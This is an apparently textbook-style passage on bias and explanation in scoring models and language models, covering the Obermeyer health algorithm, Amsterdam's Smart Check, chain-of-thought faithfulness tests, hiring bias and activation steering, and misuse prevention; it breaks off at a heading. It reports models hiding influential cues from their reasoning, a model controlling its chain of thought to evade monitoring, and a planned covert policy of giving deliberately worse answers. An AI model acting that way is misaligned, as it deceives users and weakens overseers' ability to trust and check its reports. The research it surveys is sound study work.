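A model learns from recorded outcomes, called *labels*, and a badly chosen label can bias it even if its predictions are accurate. The standard example is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients with complex needs for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that it predicted how much patients would cost, not how ill they would be. Black patients had less access to care, so they cost less than equally sick white patients and received lower scores.

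Patients at or above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically. At that level, black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to a summary from the business school Chicago Booth. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified, but would have made up 46.5% without the bias.

An explanation of the factors behind a score would probably not have revealed this. The algorithm used insurance records, such as past diagnoses, treatments and costs, but not the patient's race. A faithful explanation of a sick black patient's low score might have listed few hospital visits and low past spending. Both would have been true, and a doctor could easily have taken them as signs of good health. A readable model trained to predict cost would have had the same fault.

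The usual fairness measures would also have missed the bias if the developer had calculated them on cost, because the scores predicted cost about equally well for both races. The most useful disclosure would have been the line "this score predicts spending", shown to someone who knew that spending and illness diverge. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the actual health of patients with the same score. The manufacturer confirmed the finding on more than 3.5 million patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined cost with the number of chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

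Developers can check for such a fault before building the full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that used records from only 1,024 patients to compare three possible targets: total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the health algorithm and shows that adding inputs can make matters worse when the target is only a stand-in for what people care about, because the extra inputs help the model predict the wrong thing.

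Bias also enters through the *sample*. A bank only learns whether people repay if it lends to them. If its loan officers used to refuse all but the safest women, its records contain few women with ordinary credit risk. The bank also doesn't know how many of the women it refused would have repaid, so it cannot calculate the true positive rate in the table above from its own files. It can get some of the missing information by checking how refused applicants repaid other lenders, or by lending to a small random sample of people just below the cut-off and accepting the losses.

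The third way bias can enter a scoring model is through *proxies*, such as postcodes. Deleting the postcode is rarely enough, because other inputs may together carry the same information about ethnic origin. A developer can test for this by training a second model to predict each person's ethnic origin from the remaining inputs. If the predictions are good, the scoring model could be using that information too.

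Leaving out the protected characteristic can do harm. Among people COMPAS rated high risk, 47.5% of the women and 61.2% of the men were arrested again within two years, so a judge who reads the label the same way for both will be too hard on women. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examined a risk model whose records of family medical history were less complete for black patients. Without race as an input, the model underestimated their risk. Adding race raised black patients' share of the half rated higher risk from 66.1% to 74.4%, which in that setting meant better access to screening.

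### Ways of changing the model

A better target is the best remedy where one exists. Otherwise a developer can change the training data, the training process or the cut-off.

*Reweighting* gives some past cases more weight than others during training. Suppose, as in the example, the bank's records show 60 repaid loans out of 100 in group A and 40 out of 100 in group B. The developer gives each repaid loan in group A a weight of 0.83 and each defaulted one 1.25, and swaps these weights for group B. Both groups then appear to repay half the time (60 × 0.83 and 40 × 1.25 are both about 50), so the model is less likely to lower scores for traits associated with group B. This corrects the difference if it came from prejudiced or careless records, but if group B really does default more often, for example because its members have less secure jobs, the bank is knowingly training the model on false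 repayment rates.

A *constraint in training* changes what the computer tries to achieve. It might minimise

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{gap between the groups}$$

where a larger λ makes the computer give up more accuracy to close the gap. The difficulty is that it will close the gap by whatever route costs least accuracy. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven who wrote a report on these methods for the Dutch human rights institute, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that there are "a billion ways" to select equal numbers of men and women. Many of them have nothing to do with the reason for wanting equal numbers. A model could meet the target by approving some women almost at random.

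*Separate thresholds* change the cut-off for one group without changing the model. In the example, approving three more people in group B would raise the four-fifths ratio to 0.8. If one of the three repaid, precision in group B would fall only from 80% to 77%. This method takes little work and is easy to understand, but two people with the same score can get different decisions because of their group. Where the groups are sexes or races, that is often unlawful in itself.

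The last option is to drop the system, which makes sense if no trustworthy label exists or if the model does the job no better than the people it would replace. Weerts adds that no fairness method can determine whether a difference is justified or which comparison group is right. She would have a lawyer, a data scientist and someone who knows the field decide both together.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

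Amsterdam tried most of this on a real system and then let outsiders examine the results. The fullest account is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model, the code and the city's documents. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so Lighthouse sent its tests to officials, who ran them and returned the totals. Lighthouse had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly.

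Amsterdam began designing the system, Smart Check, in 2019. At the time, caseworkers decided which welfare applications looked suspicious enough to pass to investigators, who could demand bank statements and visit homes. More than half of those investigations found nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Smart Check was meant to take over this screening, reduce the number of investigations, ensure that a larger share were justified, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

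The developers chose a readable model, an explainable boosting machine. It calculated a risk score from 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The inputs did not include sex, nationality or age, and the city tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. A score above 0.56 sent the application for investigation.

The training data were weaker than the model. They came from about 3,400 past investigations, so they reflected caseworkers' judgement about whom to investigate. The city also admitted that its labels were open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with.

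The city then had to choose a measure of fairness. Lighthouse's figures for the first model show how much depended on the choice:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

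The model treats non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice is defensible, but it can hide unequal risks for blameless applicants. The figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch ones had nothing to investigate. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group, the risk of investigation would be 28% for a blameless Dutch applicant and 37% for a blameless non-Dutch one.

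For the first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reviewed the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, the Pulitzer Center reports. Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers, whose mistakes disproportionately affected women and Dutch nationals.

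The developers responded by reweighting the training data. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, they did the opposite. On the old applications, the reweighted model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of both groups. But the gap in the last measure in the table grew, and so did the gap between parents and other applicants. The city had not checked whether the model was unfair to parents.

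Some critics thought better figures would not be enough. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, had already persuaded the city to drop age and several other inputs. In March 2022 it asked the city to abandon the experiment, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that scoring everyone was disproportionate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave immigrant women worse off without anyone noticing.

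The city went ahead with a pilot of Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications in mid-2023. The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Smart Check also increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

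Lighthouse could explain the extra investigations but not the reversal. The model was trained on data in which most cases were suspect, so a cut-off of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants, and the city could have raised it. The reversal may have come from reweighting that suited the old applications but not the new ones, and chance may have contributed. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would be a gap of 3.3 percentage points, which is within the margin of error of about 3.6. If it had wrongly flagged 25% of the men, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The project manager wanted another 12 months of testing, which might have settled the question, but more people would have been wrongly investigated.

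Because the model was readable, council members could object to particular inputs, and journalists could invent an applicant and follow how the model scored them. Readability did not expose the bias, however. Someone reading the model could see how a second address changed the score, but not whether immigrants had more addresses on file or whether investigators had judged them more harshly in the past. The city found both the original bias and its reversal by checking flagged applications and counting the mistakes by nationality and sex, which it could have done with an opaque model.

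Despite the city's openness, the public record is not up to date. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claim, made before the pilot, that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process does.

Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, despite the bias it had found in their decisions. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called its cancellation "a bit like no decision". According to the Pulitzer Center, the city has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

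## Explaining language models and correcting their hidden bias

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring model with a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. It pastes the whole application into a prompt, asks for a decision, and gets back "Reject" with a fluent paragraph of reasons. The bank no longer needs LIME or SHAP to produce an explanation, but the paragraph can misrepresent how the model reached its decision, as any other explanation can. Bias is also harder to rule out, because the prompt includes names, schools and wording that a scoring model never receives.

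### Why stated reasons are an output

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates which tokens are likely to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It writes the reasons for a decision the same way it writes the decision. No step compares the sentence "her debts are too high" with the calculation that led to "Reject".

If the model writes its reasons after the decision, they cannot have caused it. Many recent models instead write out their reasoning before the answer, in a *chain of thought*. The answer then depends partly on the reasoning, because the model processes its own earlier text as it writes. But the application is still in the prompt, so a name or an address can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

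Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful, and no single test catches them all:

| What goes wrong | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The model has in effect settled on an answer, and the reasoning only justifies it | Insert a cue that might influence the answer | The answer changes, but the reasoning leaves out the cue |
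| The model needs to write something to reach its answer, but the words don't describe the calculation | Delete or alter parts of the reasoning | Performance doesn't fall as expected |
| The exact wording carries hidden information | Paraphrase the reasoning | Performance falls, although the meaning is the same |

The cue test matters most for decisions about people, because an applicant's race or sex could influence an answer and go unmentioned.

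### How the cue test works

1. Ask the model a question that it answers correctly.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the answer the cue suggests.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases admits that the cue had an influence.

If the cue changes 100 answers and its influence is stated in the reasoning for 40 of them, the score is 40%. *CRoS* (2026) scores models this way. It uses open-ended questions because a model guessing among a few options will sometimes pick the suggested one by chance.

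A low score shows that the reasoning omits something that mattered. A high score is weaker evidence, because it covers only the cue that the tester planted. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the same model can give different answers and explanations to an identical prompt, so a tester should run each prompt several times before concluding that the cue, rather than chance, changed the answer.

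### What the tests have found

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues added cues to prompts, such as crediting an answer to an expert. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the models' reasoning never mentioned them. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

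*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises both studies and repeats the second on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Among the types of hint, the rate was lowest, at 35.5%, when the hint was an answer the model had supposedly given earlier.

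These figures don't establish progress since 2025. The rates depend on the method used to judge whether a passage of reasoning "acknowledges" a hint. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The rates also depend on the kind of hint. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

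Reasoning models usually keep the chain of thought separate from the answer that the user sees. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where the model had given the wrong answer that the hint suggested:

| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
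| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the best performer in Young's other paper, mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its visible answer in 92.5% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in none of its 819 answers. These numbers are rough, because the search counted common words such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear for other reasons, and because some models might have given the same wrong answer without the hint. Still, the gap between reasoning and visible answer is large, and it matters to anyone who sees only the answer, as a refused applicant normally would.

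### The newest models

Some of the newest models appear to reveal less in their reasoning than older ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in the wording.

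Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind also calls its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than past models, though its reasoning is still legible. They report a better trend at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, which still finds unfaithful reasoning in its own tests but less of it in more powerful models. None of the three companies publishes a full set of faithfulness tests. Google DeepMind doesn't report faithfulness systematically, and the other two measure it differently. Outsiders cannot repeat the tests without the raw reasoning, which developers have some reason to withhold because competitors could train their own models on it.

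The companies mainly want to catch AI agents that misbehave, and their results don't provide an error rate for loan decisions. But a bank that quotes a model's reasoning in a refusal letter relies on the same kind of text.

### What stated reasons can predict

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, think that cue tests give too gloomy a picture. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short profiles of people and asked for a yes-or-no judgement with an explanation, for example on whether a patient had heart disease. Other language models then predicted the answer for a real case that differed in at most two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement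 that the explanation delivered:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanation improved predictions more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models' explanations draw on some information about the models that outsiders lack.

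So the reasons are worth reading, but they are not good enough to rely on in an individual case, because 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. The principle sounded neutral, so reading the first explanation alone would not have shown that the model applied it inconsistently.

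Mayne and colleagues found little sign that models' explanations concealed social bias in general. When the models predicted people's incomes, a change in education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but a change in sex or race did not.

### Karvonen and Marks's test of hiring decisions

Swapping the sexes this way is a paired test, which doesn't depend on the model's explanation of its own behaviour. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied this test to hiring. They gave each of 111 real CVs from people in information technology different names and pronouns, to signal a black or white man or woman, and asked models whether to interview the candidate.

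Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias:

- a short reminder that discrimination is illegal
- an emphatic warning that demographic characteristics must not affect the decision in either direction, because of the legal consequences
- advice to check for hidden assumptions, such as a job requirement that isn't really necessary
- a long statement of fairness principles, which warns that a language model may favour one group even with good intentions

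With a simple prompt, the instructions worked, and the four open-weight models tested had racial gaps in interview rates of no more than about two percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from Meta's careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only "Yes" or "No".

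Asking those three for brief reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told models to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. (Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under that rule, so Karvonen and Marks used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead.) The largest gap averaged 12 points across the four instructions, and particular combinations of model, instruction and context had gaps of up to 15 points.

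Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's page caused the gaps, but deleting it made little difference. Text from General Motors or the software company Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, but found no mention of race or gender as a factor. They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, using a version of the prompt in which it interviewed black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 CVs, its decision changed when the name changed, but the cause never appeared in its written reasoning.

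One of those CVs described about 20 years of mostly military IT work. When the name on it was Tamika Williams, the model listed the government background and the unpolished format as concerns but recommended an interview because of the experience. When the name was Todd Baker, the model listed the same strengths but rejected him, largely because of the background and the format. Each explanation looks reasonable on its own, so a candidate who received only one could not have spotted the problem.

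A single changed decision can be due to chance, so testers count the changes in each direction. Suppose that out of 100 CVs, 12 get an interview only with the black name and four only with the white name, a gap of 8 percentage points. If names made no difference, each of the 16 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8% of the time, so the tester would need more CVs. Karvonen and Marks used a test based on this idea, then averaged the results for the four instructions. They calculated their margins of error as if the four sets of results were independent, but all four come from the same CVs, so the true margins may be somewhat wider.

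Even so, an employer can be fairly confident that a model's passing a bias test with a simplified prompt is poor evidence of how it will behave with the prompt the employer actually uses. Adding a paragraph about company culture to the prompt is enough reason to test again.

### Searching for biases that nobody listed

Karvonen and Marks chose in advance which characteristics to test. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that automates this choice. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests factors that might affect decisions. The program then writes two versions of each application, one emphasising the suggested factor and one removing it, and compares the decisions. It reports a factor only if its effect is statistically significant and the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the changed decisions.

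They tried this on seven models and three tasks, including 2,500 artificial loan applications. Five models approved women slightly more often than men, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Three favoured applicants with better English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points, and two favoured a formal tone. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often. In one case where its decision changed, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

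Arcuschin and colleagues call any systematic shift a "bias" and leave others to judge whether it is unfair. The bank, for instance, would have to ask whether fluent English is related to repaying a loan or is mainly a proxy for national origin.

The method found 34 of 40 biases that the researchers had secretly planted. It can miss any bias the first model doesn't suggest. It also counts a factor as disclosed even if the tested model mentions it in its reasoning only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast often did this, for example by describing an applicant's background as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Grok therefore had few hidden biases by this measure, but a factor it dismissed could still have affected its decisions.

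### Correcting bias inside the model

Since instructions proved unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to stop the models from using race and gender at all. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents each token as a list of numbers, called *activations*. One can think of the list as a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers. Researchers have found that a concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in that space. Karvonen and Marks find that direction and cancel differences along it, in four steps:

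1. **Average each group.** They ran the model on short artificial scenarios about people from two groups, and averaged the activations **h** for each group at each layer:

$$\mathbf{r}_{+} = \text{average of } \mathbf{h} \text{ over group 1}, \qquad \mathbf{r}_{-} = \text{average of } \mathbf{h} \text{ over group 2}$$

2. **Take the scaled difference.** They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number by its standard deviation σ, so that naturally variable numbers would not dominate. (The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero.) They then scaled the result to length 1:

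$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{\mathbf{r}_{+}-\mathbf{r}_{-}}{\sigma+\epsilon}, \qquad \mathbf{u} = \frac{\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert}$$

3. **Find the midpoint.** They measured how far each group's average lies along **u** and took the point halfway between:

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\mathbf{r}_{+}\cdot\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{r}_{-}\cdot\mathbf{u})$$

4. **Shift every input to the midpoint.** While the model reads a real CV, the program changes each activation **v** at every token and layer:

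$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u} - b)\,\mathbf{u}$$

Suppose the averages for white and black candidates lie at 4 and 2 along the race direction, so the midpoint is 3. A CV at 4.6 moves down by 1.6, and a CV at 1.9 moves up by 1.1. Both end up at 3, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell them apart. The rest of each activation does not change. To correct for gender as well, the program subtracts a second term of the same form.

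The simpler option of setting the value to zero damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers. Moving to the midpoint was gentler. It usually reduced the gap in interview rates to less than one percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. The table shows what else changed. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the interview rates are for the realistic prompts:

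| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The models lose little general ability, except for Gemma-3 12B. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the removal of bias, but that seems to overstate its role in Gemma-3 12B. If one of two equally large groups trails by 12 points and catches up completely, the overall rate rises by only 6 points, but this model's rate rose by 13.5. The edit probably also made the model more lenient for reasons unrelated to race or gender. An employer should therefore check how an edit changes the quality of decisions as well as the gap between groups.

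The correction also worked on a cue that was not used to build it. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from CVs and added membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory, and the correction removed most of the difference. This is an advantage over deleting names, because CVs contain many such clues.

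Editing individual units of a network works less well. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, looked for units associated with race in three smaller models and reversed the effect of the ones they selected. Some biased predictions changed, but much of the bias remained because the models spread information about race over many units, some responding to words for a group and others to countries, languages or surnames. Karvonen and Marks may have had better results because they shifted whole activations in every layer, while Hu and colleagues changed only selected units in the last four layers.

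The main practical obstacle is that an employer using a commercial model over the internet cannot see or change its activations. The employer has to run an open-weight model itself or persuade the developer to make the correction. Karvonen and Marks tested the edit only on open-weight models, and only for two races and two genders.

### Differences that appear only inside the model

Looking inside a model can also reveal differences between groups that don't show in its behaviour. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, studied how three small models represent a user's competence. They averaged the activations for sentences that an expert might write and for sentences from a beginner, and took the difference, **e**, as a direction for expertise. A user's expertise score is how far the activation **h** at the end of the prompt lies along it:

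$$E = \mathbf{h}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{e}}{\lVert\mathbf{e}\rVert}$$

They asked 100 work questions for each of 20 occupations and added a remark such as "For reference, I'm a woman". The score was sensible in some respects, such as being higher for adults than for children, but it also varied with race and income. Gemma-2 2B gave white and black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2 9B gave high scores to users who were black, Hispanic or on a low income. The reading level of the models' answers varied with income but hardly with race or gender.

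Fuentes and Mueller also tested hiring with 111 IT CVs and found no significant difference in hiring rates by race or gender. They describe differences in the internal signals in their main text, but contradict this in an appendix, where they report no significant differences in expertise scores either. The average scores there are nearly identical across groups for two of the models, and for Gemma-2 9B they are slightly higher for black candidates on one of two measures. So the evidence of hidden differences comes mainly from the work questions.

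Fuentes and Mueller count such a difference as a bias even before it affects anyone, because they define bias to include any influence of an irrelevant attribute on the model's internal estimate of ability. Their best argument is that the estimate can affect decisions. When they pushed Gemma-2 2B's activations towards expertise, its hiring rate rose from 49.6% to 74.6%, and when they pushed the other way, it fell to 24.8%. A difference that has no effect today could matter after someone changes the prompt, just as Karvonen and Marks's models looked fair until the prompt mentioned Meta.

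But bias has so far meant a difference in how a system treats people, and if the output is the same, nobody has been treated differently. It is also unclear what the score measures. In Llama-3 8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, which is odd if the score is the model's estimate of their competence. And a model has to represent gender, at least to get pronouns right, so a difference in activations is not in itself evidence of bias.

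The question would be easier if internal differences reliably predicted later discrimination. Karvonen and Marks looked into this and found a suggestive link between race- and gender-related activity in a model and its bias under realistic prompts. They had too few models to be confident, and they could not consistently predict which instructions would fail. For now, it seems best to treat an internal difference as a reason to run more paired tests, and to reserve the word "bias" for what those tests find. (Developers also use internal signals to detect harmful requests, which raises different problems.)

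### Where the results conflict

The bias in favour of women and minorities is consistent in tests where a model makes a yes-or-no decision on an application. Every gender effect that Arcuschin and colleagues found in hiring, lending and admissions favoured women, and every racial effect favoured the minority group. Their hiring effects were roughly 3 to 5 points, smaller than those Karvonen and Marks found.

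The direction of a model's bias can change with the question. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 on CVs that differed only in names or pronouns. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man, and they generally rated women as better qualified. But most of the models offered women less pay. The gap averaged under three cents in the dollar across industries and reached 11 cents in the worst case, for consulting jobs with one version of Mistral's prompt. A company that tested only the interview stage would conclude that its system favoured women, and could miss that it underpaid them.

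Models also lean towards stereotypes when they have almost no other information. Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, asked five open-weight models ambiguous questions about men and women. The right answer was always that nobody could tell, but when the models guessed anyway, they usually chose the stereotypical answer. This doesn't contradict the hiring results, because a CV gives far more information about a person than an ambiguous question does. But it means a stereotype benchmark can't replace a test of the actual decision. Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that models may overcompensate when a question looks like a test of discrimination, which could explain the whole pattern, but they did not test this.

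Findings are also mixed on whether written reasoning reduces bias. In Pearman and colleagues' tests, asking Llama-3 8B to think step by step raised its share of right answers on one benchmark from 43% to 76%. On another benchmark, the same request doubled the preference for stereotypes in QwQ, a model trained to reason. Pearman and colleagues add that bias persists inside the models, since a simple program could usually predict from the activations whether the answer would be stereotypical. This is weak evidence, because even an unbiased model's activations should contain clues to its coming answer.

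Asking a model for its reasoning can also change its decision. Gerszberg and colleagues found that asking for reasons made models 15% to 40% less likely to hire a candidate and did not reliably reduce bias. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, reasoning removed a racial gap in one setting. So if a bank gets only "Reject" from a model and asks for reasons when the applicant complains, the explanation may belong to a decision the model would not have made the first time. The bank should ask for the reasoning in the original prompt and keep it with the exact version of the model. Even then, EU law requires the bank to explain the procedure it "actually applied", and the model's own account is not enough to establish what that was.

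## Preventing misuse

Even if a bank explains its loan model accurately and corrects the model's bias, a fraudster can still use the model to learn which false answers get a loan approved. Preventing misuse is separate work that starts before training and continues after release. People sometimes get past each of the safeguards below, so developers use several at once. Most of these safeguards also have drawbacks for honest users.

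### Listing misusers and harms

The developer first lists who might misuse the system, what they would do with it, whom they would hurt, and how much the system would add to what they can already do. For the loan model, the list would include the fraudster, the sales staff looking for desperate people, and perhaps a landlord who buys scores to screen tenants. A general-purpose model needs a much longer list, and records of past misuse are a good place to start.

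Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (using one model's outputs to train a competing one). The users included criminals, suspected state-sponsored hackers, commercial spyware vendors, and state propaganda institutions.

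A misuser's skill is now a poor guide to how much harm to expect. A lone activist, several criminals and a state espionage operator each attacked many victims, in campaigns that Anthropic thinks would have required many skilled people a year earlier. One Russian-speaking operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe, and used AI to automate much of the work. A developer that leaves lone individuals off its list of potential misusers because they lack expertise is probably making a mistake.

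Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, and it could choose only from the misuse it had noticed. The cases show what people attempt, but not how often. A developer that keeps a dated list of the misuses it expects can later compare the list with real cases to see how much it foresaw.

### Writing a usage policy

A usage policy lists the uses that the developer has ruled out. "Do not use this model harmfully" is too vague for a bank to follow. A better policy would read, "This model estimates whether an applicant will repay a personal loan. Do not use it for mortgages, tenancies or hiring, or to choose people for marketing." Criminals will ignore it, but it prevents honest mistakes and gives the developer grounds for closing an account. A vague policy also leads cautious users to avoid work that the developer would have allowed.

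Legislators sometimes ban a use of AI themselves. "Nudification" apps turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. The EU agreed to ban them after an outcry over images made with Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The ban, in Article 5 of the AI Act, took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers child sexual abuse material and sexual or intimate content made without the person's consent. Nobody may put a system on the EU market to make such content, or without reasonable safety measures to prevent it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The ban also covers deployers.

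The requirement for safety measures applies well beyond specialised apps. The developer of a general image generator must now make fake nudes hard to produce, because forbidding them in its terms of use is no longer enough. How much it must do will depend largely on which measures regulators accept as reasonable. A photograph doesn't show whether the person in it consented, so cautious developers will probably block some lawful images too. It is too early to know whether the ban reduces the abuse.

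Users also need to know what the policy is. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it planned to have the model give subtly worse answers to prompts that seemed aimed at building advanced language models, without telling the user. Critics objected that academics testing the model would get misleading results, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the reversal a day after the launch. Anthropic said it would instead send such requests to a weaker model and tell the user. Users can't tell a secret safeguard from a fault, so they can't complain when it is applied to them by mistake.

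### Removing dangerous training data

Before training a model, a developer can scan the training documents and remove any that contain material such as methods for making a virus more dangerous. A model trained without them is less able to provide such information if other safeguards fail. This matters most for specialised biological models, which work with data such as genetic sequences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that these models cannot assess a user's intent or refuse a request, so preventing misuse depends mostly on controls outside the model.

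Filtering also removes knowledge that honest researchers need. For example, scientists have to know how to grow a germ to make a live vaccine against it.

Filtering a model's training data does not reliably remove a dangerous skill. Anthropic tested whether its Mythos 5 model could predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The model did better than specialised protein models, although the company had not explicitly trained it for this. The skill seems to have come from general biological knowledge, and a filter that removed all of that knowledge would leave the model useless for biology. Hacking is even harder to filter out, because a programmer has to find a security flaw before repairing it, just as an attacker has to find one.

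### Training the model to refuse

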